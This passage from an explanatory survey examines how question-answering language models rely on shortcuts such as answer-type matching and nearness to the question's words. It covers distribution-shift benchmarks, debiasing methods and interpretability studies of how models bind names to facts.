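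| New test set | Models' average drop in F1 | People's drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia set addressed a separate worry. Developers had been measuring their models against the same SQuAD test for years, and might have tuned them to its particular questions. A drop on a new test has three possible parts:

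drop = tuning to the old test + change of source + luck in which questions were drawn

The new Wikipedia test set comes from the same source as the original, and chance accounts for only about 0.6 points of difference in either direction. Models' scores fell less than people's on this set, so there is little sign that the models were tuned to the original test set. The much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come mainly from the difference in text.

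Scores fell less for stronger models. On Amazon reviews, they fell from 77.2 to 56.2 for a version of BiDAF and from 92.7 to 80.8 for a large BERT, while human scores fell from 95.1 to 92.1. These models all date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures don't indicate how a current model would do.

Miller and colleagues could not find the cause of the drops. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions they checked required world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage's, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD, and more of the *New York Times* answers were people. But reweighting the models' SQuAD scores to match the new mix of questions explained very little of the change, so a different share of who-questions did not cause the drops. The results don't show whether answer-type matching contributed, because that shortcut depends on how many people a passage names, which they did not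 count.

Training on several datasets helped some models. Fisch and colleagues organised a competition in which teams trained models on six datasets and the models were tested on 12 others. The best system averaged an F1 of 72.5, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT model. One entry also beat every SQuAD-only model on the Reddit and Amazon questions, but many others were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone.

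### What an average can hide

A model's SQuAD score closely predicted its score on each of Miller and colleagues' four test sets. Awadalla and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their 350 models, including those trained with two methods designed to improve robustness. This seems reassuring, because models that led by exploiting cues peculiar to SQuAD should have lost their lead on other datasets.

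Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that an average score on outside data can hide failures. In widely used benchmarks for distribution shift, they found coherent groups of items on which models with higher in-distribution scores did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the outside test, yet the average over the whole test still rose with the in-distribution score. The researchers searched for such groups deliberately, so the result doesn't show what happens on a typical item.

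There is also the simpler problem that the two datasets may share a spurious cue.

### Two ways to rank ten models

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether outside datasets expose shortcuts. They ranked ten SQuAD-trained models by exact match on each of five outside datasets. For each of five cues, they also ranked the models by how much accuracy they lost on SQuAD questions that the cue can't solve, splitting the questions by Mikula and colleagues' method. The cues were nearness to the question's words, a matching entity, matching keywords, shared words and answer length. If outside datasets expose shortcuts, the models that score best on them should rely least on the cues.

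To compare rankings, they used *Kendall's tau* (τ), which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose models A, B, C and D are listed from least to most reliant on a cue, and their scores on an outside dataset rank them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one pair, A and B, switches, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

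The table compares the ranking of ten models by score on each dataset with three rankings by reliance on cues. The overall ranking combines the models' positions on all five cues. The number of reversed pairs, out of 45, follows from the published ranks, and the values of τ include a small correction for ties.

| Score on | τ, all cues | Reversed pairs, all cues | τ, nearness | τ, entity | Top model |
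|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.42 | DeBERTa-Large |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | DeBERTa-Large |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.54 | T5-Large |
| SQuAD validation | 0.70 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.49 | DeBERTa-Large and ELECTRA-Large (tied) |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | ELECTRA-Large |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.20 | T5-Large |

The clearest result is that ranking these models by their Natural Questions scores shows almost nothing about which of them relied on the cues. Scores on ordinary SQuAD questions are a better guide. The evidence that some outside datasets are better guides than SQuAD is much weaker, since TriviaQA's advantage depends on two pairs of models.

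SQuAD also has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used the same validation questions to measure reliance on cues and to compute the SQuAD scores. A model that did badly on the questions a cue can't solve therefore lost points in both rankings. The two rankings might have agreed less if the researchers had used separate questions.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that models score so badly on Natural Questions and SearchQA because of the datasets' format. SearchQA's passages are strings of Google search snippets with markers between the sections, and passages in Natural Questions contain references that SQuAD's lack. A model may therefore lose points because the layout is unfamiliar. The scores fit this explanation. XLM-RoBERTa-Large and RoBERTa-Base are almost level on SQuAD, at 84.7 and 84.8, but on Natural Questions they score 44.1 and 62.8. XLM-RoBERTa-Large is also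 slightly ahead on TriviaQA and NewsQA, so the gap on Natural Questions is hard to explain as a general difference in reading.

### The wrong model at the top

In the example with four models, τ was fairly high, but anyone who picked the top scorer would have picked B, even though A relied least on the cue. If the outside scores had ranked the models A, D, C, B, τ would have been zero, but the top scorer would have been the right choice.

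ELECTRA-Large relied least on the cues overall, but on TriviaQA, whose ranking agreed best with the cue ranking, DeBERTa-Large came first, by 47.98 to 47.90. On SearchQA, with a τ of only 0.25, ELECTRA-Large came first by a wide margin. A correlation over ten models mostly reflects how well a test separates strong models from weak ones, and the weakest in this group were easy to identify, with BERT-Base last on nearly everything. Someone choosing a model cares about the few at the top, where the differences are small.

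T5-Large scored highest on NewsQA and Natural Questions, but it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy when a cue didn't apply, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large. T5-Large may still be a reasonable choice. About three-quarters of the difference comes from answer length, a cue on which people also show a large gap. On nearness, where people show almost no gap, T5-Large had the smallest drop of all ten models.

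### The entity cue

For the cue closest to answer-type matching, agreement was modest on every dataset. Of the five outside datasets, only NewsQA did better than SQuAD validation, with 0.54 against 0.49. The gap amounts to one pair, since NewsQA's ranking reverses ten pairs and SQuAD's reverses eleven.

One model strongly affects these figures. The downloadable RoBERTa-Base had the smallest drop on the entity cue but came only eighth on NewsQA, and it appears in seven of the ten reversed pairs. Without it, τ would be about 0.82 for NewsQA and 0.65 for SQuAD validation. NewsQA could then seem a good test of the entity cue, but the study doesn't show whether such models are rare.

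Kendall's tau also doesn't account for the size of the differences between models. Two of the models had entity drops of 2.16% and 2.17%, and their order counts as much as the order of models with drops of 1.07% and 3.70%.

### Cues that datasets share

Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each of the outside datasets and measured how much it relied on cues in SQuAD's validation questions, to find out whether those datasets contain the same cues as SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues had earlier done the same with three of the datasets and published separate figures for each cue. The table gives the average loss of accuracy from Štefánik and colleagues' 2025 study, in per cent, and three of the prediction biases from the earlier study, in points.

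| Training data | Average loss, 2025 | Matching names | Nearness | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 | – | – | – |
| SQuAD | 3.17 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3.22 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 43.2 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 | – | – | – |
| (People) | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 13.6 |

Only the model in the third row was trained on SQuAD, but all of them did worse on SQuAD questions that can't be answered from the cues. The others must have learned to use the same cues from other data. If a cue works on both SQuAD and Natural Questions, a model trained on one can score higher on the other by relying on it, even though the second dataset was meant to expose the shortcut.

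The figure of 15.28 for TriviaQA overstates the problem, because about two-thirds of the TriviaQA model's total bias in the earlier study came from answer length. The model got only 21.3% of SQuAD's longer answers right, probably because most quiz questions have short answers and it had learned to give them. This is a failure to adapt, but it has little to do with picking names.

The figures for matching names are more relevant to who-questions. The model trained on Natural Questions had a bias of 5.4 points, six times that of the model trained on SQuAD, which was about as biased as people. This fits Sen and Saffari's finding that a model could get two-thirds of its score on Natural Questions from the first word of the question. The figures call for some caution because the published split doesn't isolate passages with several matching names.

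TriviaQA agreed best with the cue ranking when used as a test, but training on it produced one of the most cue-reliant models. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a dataset works as a test and how well it works for training. They also checked dataset size, passage length and format, but none explained what makes good training data. There is no strong reason to expect a relation, because the test scores come from models trained on SQuAD, whereas the training result depends on which cues a model learns to rely on from TriviaQA.

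### Questions written to defeat a model

Bartolo and colleagues built *AdversarialQA* by keeping only questions that a SQuAD-trained model got wrong, so the dataset should be free of the cues that such models use. They counted an answer as wrong if it had an F1 overlap of 40% or less with the crowdworker's. They collected 12,000 questions each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and workers succeeded on 59% of their attempts against BiDAF and 44% against RoBERTa.

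AdversarialQA agreed with the cue ranking barely better than SQuAD validation did, and less well on the entity cue. One reason may be that models can get a question wrong for many reasons. The questions collected with a model in the loop involved more paraphrase, background knowledge and steps of inference, and people found them hard too, with F1 scores between 74 and 79 on the three test sets. A low score on AdversarialQA therefore shows that a model struggles with difficult questions, but not which shortcut, if any, caused its errors.

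Mikula and colleagues found that AdversarialQA was the only one of their outside training datasets that reduced reliance on every cue for which the SQuAD-trained model had a larger bias than people. But less reliance on cues did not reliably bring better scores on other datasets. In a large experiment reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without trying to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of outside ones. Shared cues could explain this, since a model that has unlearned a cue loses points wherever the cue still works. The unusual style of the adversarial questions could also explain it, and the results of the two studies are not enough to distinguish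 between these explanations.

### Three attempts to remove a cue

If scores on datasets from other sources measured reliance on cues, training a model to rely less on a cue should raise them. Mikula and colleagues tested this by applying three *debiasing methods* to BERT-Base on SQuAD, one cue at a time.

Resampling changes only the data. The researchers split the training questions into two groups by the cue and repeated questions from the smaller group until both were the same size.

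**LearnedMixin** uses a second model that has learned the cue, in this case a BERT trained only on the group of questions that models find easier. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible answer:

combined probability ∝ main model's probability × (cue model's probability)^*w*

The weight *w* is learned and varies from question to question. When the cue model already favours the right answer, the combined probability is high and the main model changes only slightly, so it learns mostly from questions that the cue doesn't solve. At test time, the main model answers alone.

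**Confidence regularisation** trains a new model to reproduce the probabilities of an ordinary fine-tuned model, called the teacher. For questions that the cue model answers easily, the method first flattens the teacher's probabilities, so the new model learns to answer those questions less confidently.

The table shows the results for two cues. The original model had a prediction bias of 2.5 for matching names and 8.6 for nearness. Its F1 scores were 29.8 on AdversarialQA, 67.8 on Natural Questions and 46.1 on TriviaQA.

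| Cue and method | Bias afterwards | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, resampling | 1.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Names, LearnedMixin | 0.0 | −0.1 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Names, confidence regularisation | 2.4 | −1.0 | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| Nearness, resampling | 6.7 | +0.5 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Nearness, LearnedMixin | 9.3 | +0.9 | −6.4 | +1.5 |
| Nearness, confidence regularisation | 9.7 | +1.4 | +7.5 | −0.5 |

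LearnedMixin completely removed the measurable name bias, but the model's score on Natural Questions fell by 9.5 points. Confidence regularisation raised the Natural Questions score by 7.5 points, while the bias for nearness grew by 1.1. The bias towards words shared by the question and the passage also grew, by 0.9 points, while scores on datasets from other sources rose by an average of 1.5.

The rise of about one point in the bias could easily be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once. It is more certain that scores on outside datasets improved a good deal while reliance on the cue did not fall. Confidence regularisation raised the score on Natural Questions by 3.9 to 7.5 points, whichever of six cues it was meant to address. It probably helped for a general reason, such as making the model less overconfident. A researcher who looked only at outside scores would have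 wrongly attributed the improvement to removing the cue.

LearnedMixin reduced the gap between the two groups to zero partly by making the model less accurate overall, with accuracy on the weaker group falling from 78.6 to 75.6. Resampling, the crudest method, was the only one that lowered the targeted bias for all six cues. For names, it also slightly raised accuracy on the weaker group, to 79.4. The more elaborate methods took about four times as long to train and were sensitive to their settings. The researchers had tuned those settings for the nearness cue, so tuning them for each cue might have given better results.

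All the evidence comparing scores on outside datasets with reliance on cues comes from models trained for extractive question answering, nearly all of them on one dataset at a time. It also covers few cues. Štefánik and colleagues started with seven from earlier work and kept the five that had a significant effect on most of their models. A dataset that looks useless for detecting these five might still reveal reliance on other cues.

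### When the training data is secret

Researchers can tell which question-answering data is new to a model fine-tuned only on SQuAD, but they usually can't for a general language model trained on much of the web.

Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question: How do Large Language Models perform on the Question Answering tasks?*, compared Llama 3.1 70B, without further training, with three small models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, the best small model had an F1 of 82.4 and Llama 73.7. On 1,000 questions from each of five other datasets, Llama beat all the small models on three. Llama may have generalised better, or its training data may have included similar questions or these same ones, in which case only the small models were being tested on unfamiliar data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can look robust because a benchmark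 resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, examined how much resemblance to the training data matters, using eight models whose training data is public. They took passages from six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and found later versions in Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answers. They then measured how similar in meaning each version was to the text in a model's training data. They left out every question that the model could answer without the passage.

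Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the models' training data. It fell by about eight points on SQuAD 2.0 and about two on HotpotQA for every 0.1 drop in similarity, where 1 means identical. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edits had not simply made the passages worse.

The most dramatic result, on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, deserves less weight. One model's accuracy fell from 71.1% on the most familiar passages to 12.5% on the least familiar, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The filter may be partly responsible, as with Sugawara and colleagues' hard questions from MCTest. If a model tends to answer "yes" without a passage, removing the questions it gets right that way leaves mostly questions whose answer is "no". The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues could not include the leading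 commercial models because the method requires their training data.

Researchers have tried to get around this in two ways. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then testing it on stories with mistakes added. This ensures that the test data differ from the training data, but only for a toy model. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, estimates that for at least 90% of open models, no more than 5% of a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data. It uses this estimate as a premise in an argument about closed models. The argument depends on the assumption that developers of closed models collect similar data, which outsiders can't check.

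A tester can check whether a known shortcut works on an outside dataset without knowing what the model has seen. For example, the tester can count the people named in each passage and check whether "return a person" gives the right answer. If the rule does well, the tester should expect the dataset to be of little help in detecting the shortcut. The few available figures fit this expectation. Of these three datasets, Sen and Saffari's question-word rule did worst on NewsQA, better on TriviaQA and best on Natural Questions, while agreement with the entity cue falls from 0.54 on NewsQA to 0.42 on TriviaQA and 0.20 on Natural Questions. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the check takes very little work and works just as well for a model whose training data is secret.

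## How a model picks a name internally

The tests so far evaluate a model by its answers. Researchers can also measure which words affected an answer, or examine and change the numbers the model computes while producing it. These methods can help distinguish two models that return "Priya" for different reasons, though each method has weaknesses.

### Checking the steps of a careful reader

Ray Choudhury and colleagues first set out what a model ought to do, then tested whether five models of the BERT family did it. One of their questions is which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. A reader has to:

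1. Interpret the question as a request for the film with the earlier release date.
2. Find both films in the passage, with their dates, 2003 and 1932.
3. Compare the dates.

Coreference questions depend on who or what an expression such as "he" refers to. The last step in answering them is to connect the expression to a name, and the tests focused on this step.

One test was a *counterfactual edit*, a change to the text that also changes the right answer. For comparison questions, the researchers swapped words such as "earlier" and "later". For coreference, they edited 100 passages by hand. In one, the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. The researchers added a nephew, Mike Wazowski, and made her his aunt instead, so the answer became "Wazowski". The table gives F1 scores.

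| Model | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-Large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-Base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-Medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-Small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

Most of the models seem to compare dates properly but to have trouble following a chain of references, though neither result is clear-cut. "Wazowski" is also the name closest to the word "aunt" in the edited passage, so a model could get that item right just by picking the nearest name. The edit also makes the passage harder, because the reader now has to work out that "he" is the nephew.

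The good scores on comparison depended on familiar words, so the models had apparently learned how to handle particular words rather than how to compare in general. On opposites that had not appeared in training, RoBERTa-Large's score fell to 77.2 and BERT-Base's to 58.1. Guessing would score about 50, because each question names both candidates.

### Two measures of importance that disagree

The other test used *saliency scores*, which estimate how much each word in the input mattered to an answer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues computed them in two ways. *Occlusion* hides one word at a time and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes. *Integrated gradients* starts from a blank input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up how sensitive the answer is to each word along the way.

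If a model compares dates, the word "earlier" should matter more than the question's filler words. If it follows references, the expressions that refer to the right person should matter more than the rest of the passage. The researchers reported how often the saliency scores matched this expectation and the model also answered both the original and the edited question correctly.

On comparison questions, the rate under occlusion rose from 16.3% for BERT-Small to 67.0% for RoBERTa-Large. Under integrated gradients, it fell from 86.3% to 33.8%. Larger models therefore appear to read more carefully under one method and less carefully under the other. The results also conflicted on coreference, although those percentages could come from as few as six questions for BERT-Small and 33 for RoBERTa-Large.

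Occlusion fits the edited questions better, so integrated gradients may be misleading here. But attention to the "right" word can also be a bad sign. BERT-Small got 87% of the questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28% of the others. Those three words were about twice as common in training as the rest, so the model may have relied on them too heavily.

Even an accurate saliency score shows only that a word affected the model's answer, not how the model used it. For example, "who" would matter both to a model that returns any person's name from the text and to one that uses the whole question.

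### Probes that take shortcuts

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a model computes internally when processing it. In *edge probing*, the probe uses only the numbers for one or two phrases. If it correctly predicts from them that "he" and "Leo Strauss" refer to the same person, the model must have encoded something about the connection.

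In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) asked whether edge probing results reflect how well a model answers questions. They trained two BERT models on *Quoref*, a dataset of coreference questions, updating the whole network in one and only the output layer in the other.

The researchers then removed the questions that didn't seem to need coreference. They dropped the 155 questions, out of 2,418, that a rule solved by picking the best-matching sentence and returning a phrase of the right type. They also dropped every question that either model still got right after random letters replaced the pronouns. Together, the two filters removed more than half of the questions.

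| | Frozen model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all questions | 10.2 | 69.5 |
| F1, after both filters | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Coreference probe | 81.7 | 83.1 |

The fully trained model answered the questions far better, but the probe scores differed by less than the variation between runs. The researchers blame the probe's test data. A program that looked up each pair of phrases in the training data, and guessed when the pair wasn't there, scored 78.1 without using BERT. The probe, like the models it was meant to examine, could therefore do well by using a shortcut.

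The differences were larger when they looked only at pairs that refer to the same thing. On these pairs, the best question-answering model was 13.3 points more accurate than the original BERT and the worst was 14.7 points less accurate, although overall accuracy had changed by only about two points in each case. They conclude that training on suitable questions improves the encoding of coreference. Part of the best model's gain may just come from answering "same" more often, since it lost 1.2 points on pairs that refer to different things.

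There is also a simpler explanation for the original result. BERT may have encoded most of this information before it was trained on any questions, and training on *Quoref* may have taught it to use the information. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### How GPT-2 picks the other name

Researchers can find out what a model uses to choose an answer by changing its internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for a choice between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Both candidates are people, so answer-type matching can't choose between them. The researchers also varied which name came first.

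They studied GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads pass information between words. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because its measure also requires the right name to be more probable than every other word.

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the preference for "Mary" dropped, that head had contributed to it. In this way they found a *circuit* of 26 heads that does most of the work in three stages:

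1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others pass on a signal to avoid "John".
3. A last group attends to the earlier names and copies the one that remains.

The circuit chooses the name that appears only once. As described, it doesn't use the verb "gave", so it counts as a shortcut under the definitions used for question answering, though a more refined one than returning any person. Wang and colleagues used this reliance on repetition to predict when the model would fail. Before the clause about the gift, they added a sentence about Mary, for instance that she was enjoying her day, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length doesn't explain the errors.

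The signal to avoid "John" has two parts, one for the name itself and one for the place where it first appeared. The researchers independently varied whether each part was right or wrong and measured the gap between the scores the model gave to "Mary" and "John". The normal gap of 3.55 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

| Name to avoid | Right position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
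| Right name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Wrong name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These results roughly fit a simple sum:

gap ≈ 2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *N*

*P* is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is wrong. *N* is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the wrong one. When the two parts conflict, position has the larger effect, so the model favours "John" when the position is wrong, even if the name part is correct.

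The account of the circuit is incomplete. When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy names, other heads took over and the gap shrank by only 5%. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. In the next larger GPT-2, some of the heads that directly affected the choice did not attend to either name, so the explanation may not apply even to a similar model.

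### Matching people with facts

To answer most who-questions, a model has to do more than avoid a repeated name. Suppose a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which place, which researchers call *binding*. A set of features that doesn't record which ones belong together would not be enough, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued with an example about John and Mary.

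Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that LLaMA models link related items in a text, such as a person and a country, using something like matching labels. If the text pairs Bob with Thailand, the model's activity for "Bob" combines a part for the name with a part that labels the pair, and its activity for "Thailand" carries a matching label. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model selects the country with the same label.

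The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Feng and Steinhardt swapped labels. With two people, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered correctly at least 99% of the time before any swap. When they swapped only the labels on the countries, accuracy fell to between 0 and 3%, so the model was giving each person the other's city. Swapping the labels on the people as well raised accuracy back to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

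The labels could also be more or less similar. When the researchers made two of them nearly identical, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart and did about as well as guessing. The mechanism worked more reliably in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task on which the model used a different method.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) adds that part of the model's internal activity records an item's place in the order, and that changing this part changes which items the model binds together. Feng and Steinhardt had found that changing the words' positions made little difference. Both findings can be true if the label means something like "first pair" or "second pair", however far apart the words are.

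### Who loves pie?

A label based on order works well for two or three pairs, but less well for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?" They found three signals that can lead to the answer:

- The *positional* signal says that pie is in the second clause, so the model returns the person from the second clause.
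- The *lexical* signal uses the word "pie" to find whatever goes with it.
- The *reflexive* signal is a pointer to Ann herself, which the model stored when it read "pie".

The pointer matters most for who-questions like this one. These models can only pass information from earlier words to later ones. "Ann" comes before "pie", so the model can't attach "pie" to "Ann". When it reaches "pie", it can instead attach a pointer there that refers back to Ann, and use that pointer when "pie" appears again in the question.

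All three signals normally agree. To separate them, the researchers took the internal activity from one passage, at the point just before the answer, and transplanted it into another. Here is a who-question built on their design:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?"
- Source of the transplant: "Pete loves jam, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea. Who loves jam?"

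Before the transplant, the model should answer "Tim". Afterwards, its answer shows which signal it followed.

| Signal | What the transplant carries | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The first clause | Ann |
| Lexical | The clause with "jam" | Joe |
| Reflexive | Pete | Pete |

With lists of 20 groups, the models relied almost exclusively on position when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses. The position signal was blurred there and pointed to a region of the list instead of one person.

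Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote this as a sum of scores. For the person in clause *i*:

score(*i*) = position curve at *i* + lexical bonus if *i* matches + reflexive bonus if *i* matches

The position curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right person is tenth and gets a score of 2.0 from position, while the ninth and eleventh get 1.8 each. With position alone, the model would choose the right one of these three only about 38% of the time. A pointer that adds 3.0 to the tenth person's score puts that person far ahead.

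The formula predicts one model's behaviour well. On questions whose answer comes first in its clause, such as "Who loves pie?", its predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.69 without the pointer, but only to 0.94 without the lexical signal. A formula that used only position, without blurring, scored 0.42, about the same as treating every person as equally likely.

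The transplants caused the wrong names in these experiments. On unaltered lists, the researchers report 98% accuracy. The other signals make up for the blurred position signal. Errors should be more likely when those signals are weak too. In one model, filler text between the clauses weakened the lexical signal. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal also nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

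Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that one can predict when position will be a good explanation. With ten clauses, position worked well for questions about the first three and the last, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal activity predicted this even better than the clause number did. They used only questions that the model answered correctly, so they predicted which signal determined the answer, not when the model would make a mistake.

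These results make it harder to sort models into those that understand a passage and those that use shortcuts, because the same model can answer one question mainly from the order of the clauses and the next by following a pointer to the right person. Whether it uses a shortcut depends on which signal has more influence on that particular answer. An average score could hide this variation, and a test whose passages mention only two people would probably miss it.

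### When the right pairing loses

A model may also encode the right pairing and still give the wrong answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model eight nouns paired with eight tasks, followed by 64 random tokens, and prompted it to name the task for one noun. They also trained a probe to read the answer from the model's internal activity.

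When the models were wrong, the probe found the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight tasks. To check that the probe wasn't just picking the latest task or one that stood out, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe then gave the new noun's task about half the time on average, but the rate ranged from 11% to 98% across models. The older coreference probe was not checked this way.

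They then pushed each model's activity towards the probe's answer in a version of the task with six pairs. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, so the models could use this information. The push also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

This supports the objection that a model can fail at a task it is competent to do. But the probe also failed on about two-thirds of the errors, so the objection doesn't explain most of them. The method also becomes harder to apply as models improve, because they make fewer errors. Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time, which left too few errors to analyse.

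### When the book changes hands

In "Maria lent a book to Tom, who gave it to Priya", the answer to "Who ended up with the book?" depends on a change of possession. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied such changes with boxes instead of people. For example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock. Someone then swaps the contents, and the question is what Box R contains now.

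Oh and Demberg found evidence that the four Gemma and Llama models they tested keep the original pairs and work out the effect of the swap when they reach the question, rather than updating their record of both boxes as soon as they read about the swap. The models then fetch "sock" from the place where the passage first mentioned it. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

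The old answer therefore remains available. When the researchers changed where one group of heads attended, the model's score for "rabbit" rose sharply. If models handle people in the same way, some wrong answers should name an earlier holder of the book. The researchers did not test this, and a story in which the book passes from one person to another is less explicit than an instruction to swap two boxes.

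### From lists to ordinary passages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, artificial texts that repeat one sentence pattern. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) extends the approach to extractive question answering. The experiments on names and binding mostly compare candidates of the same type, so they show how a model chooses among several people, but not how "who" leads it to consider only people, which is also part of answer-type matching. These experiments also require access to a model's internal activity, which most outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models.

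Similar mistakes occur in practical tasks. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that chose the correct tool for sending an email but sent it to the wrong Alex. In the paper's combined results, no model chose the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes acted on the wrong person, event or document. The study covered only the agents' actions, so it can't show whether they had lost track of the right Alex or had never worked out which one the user meant.
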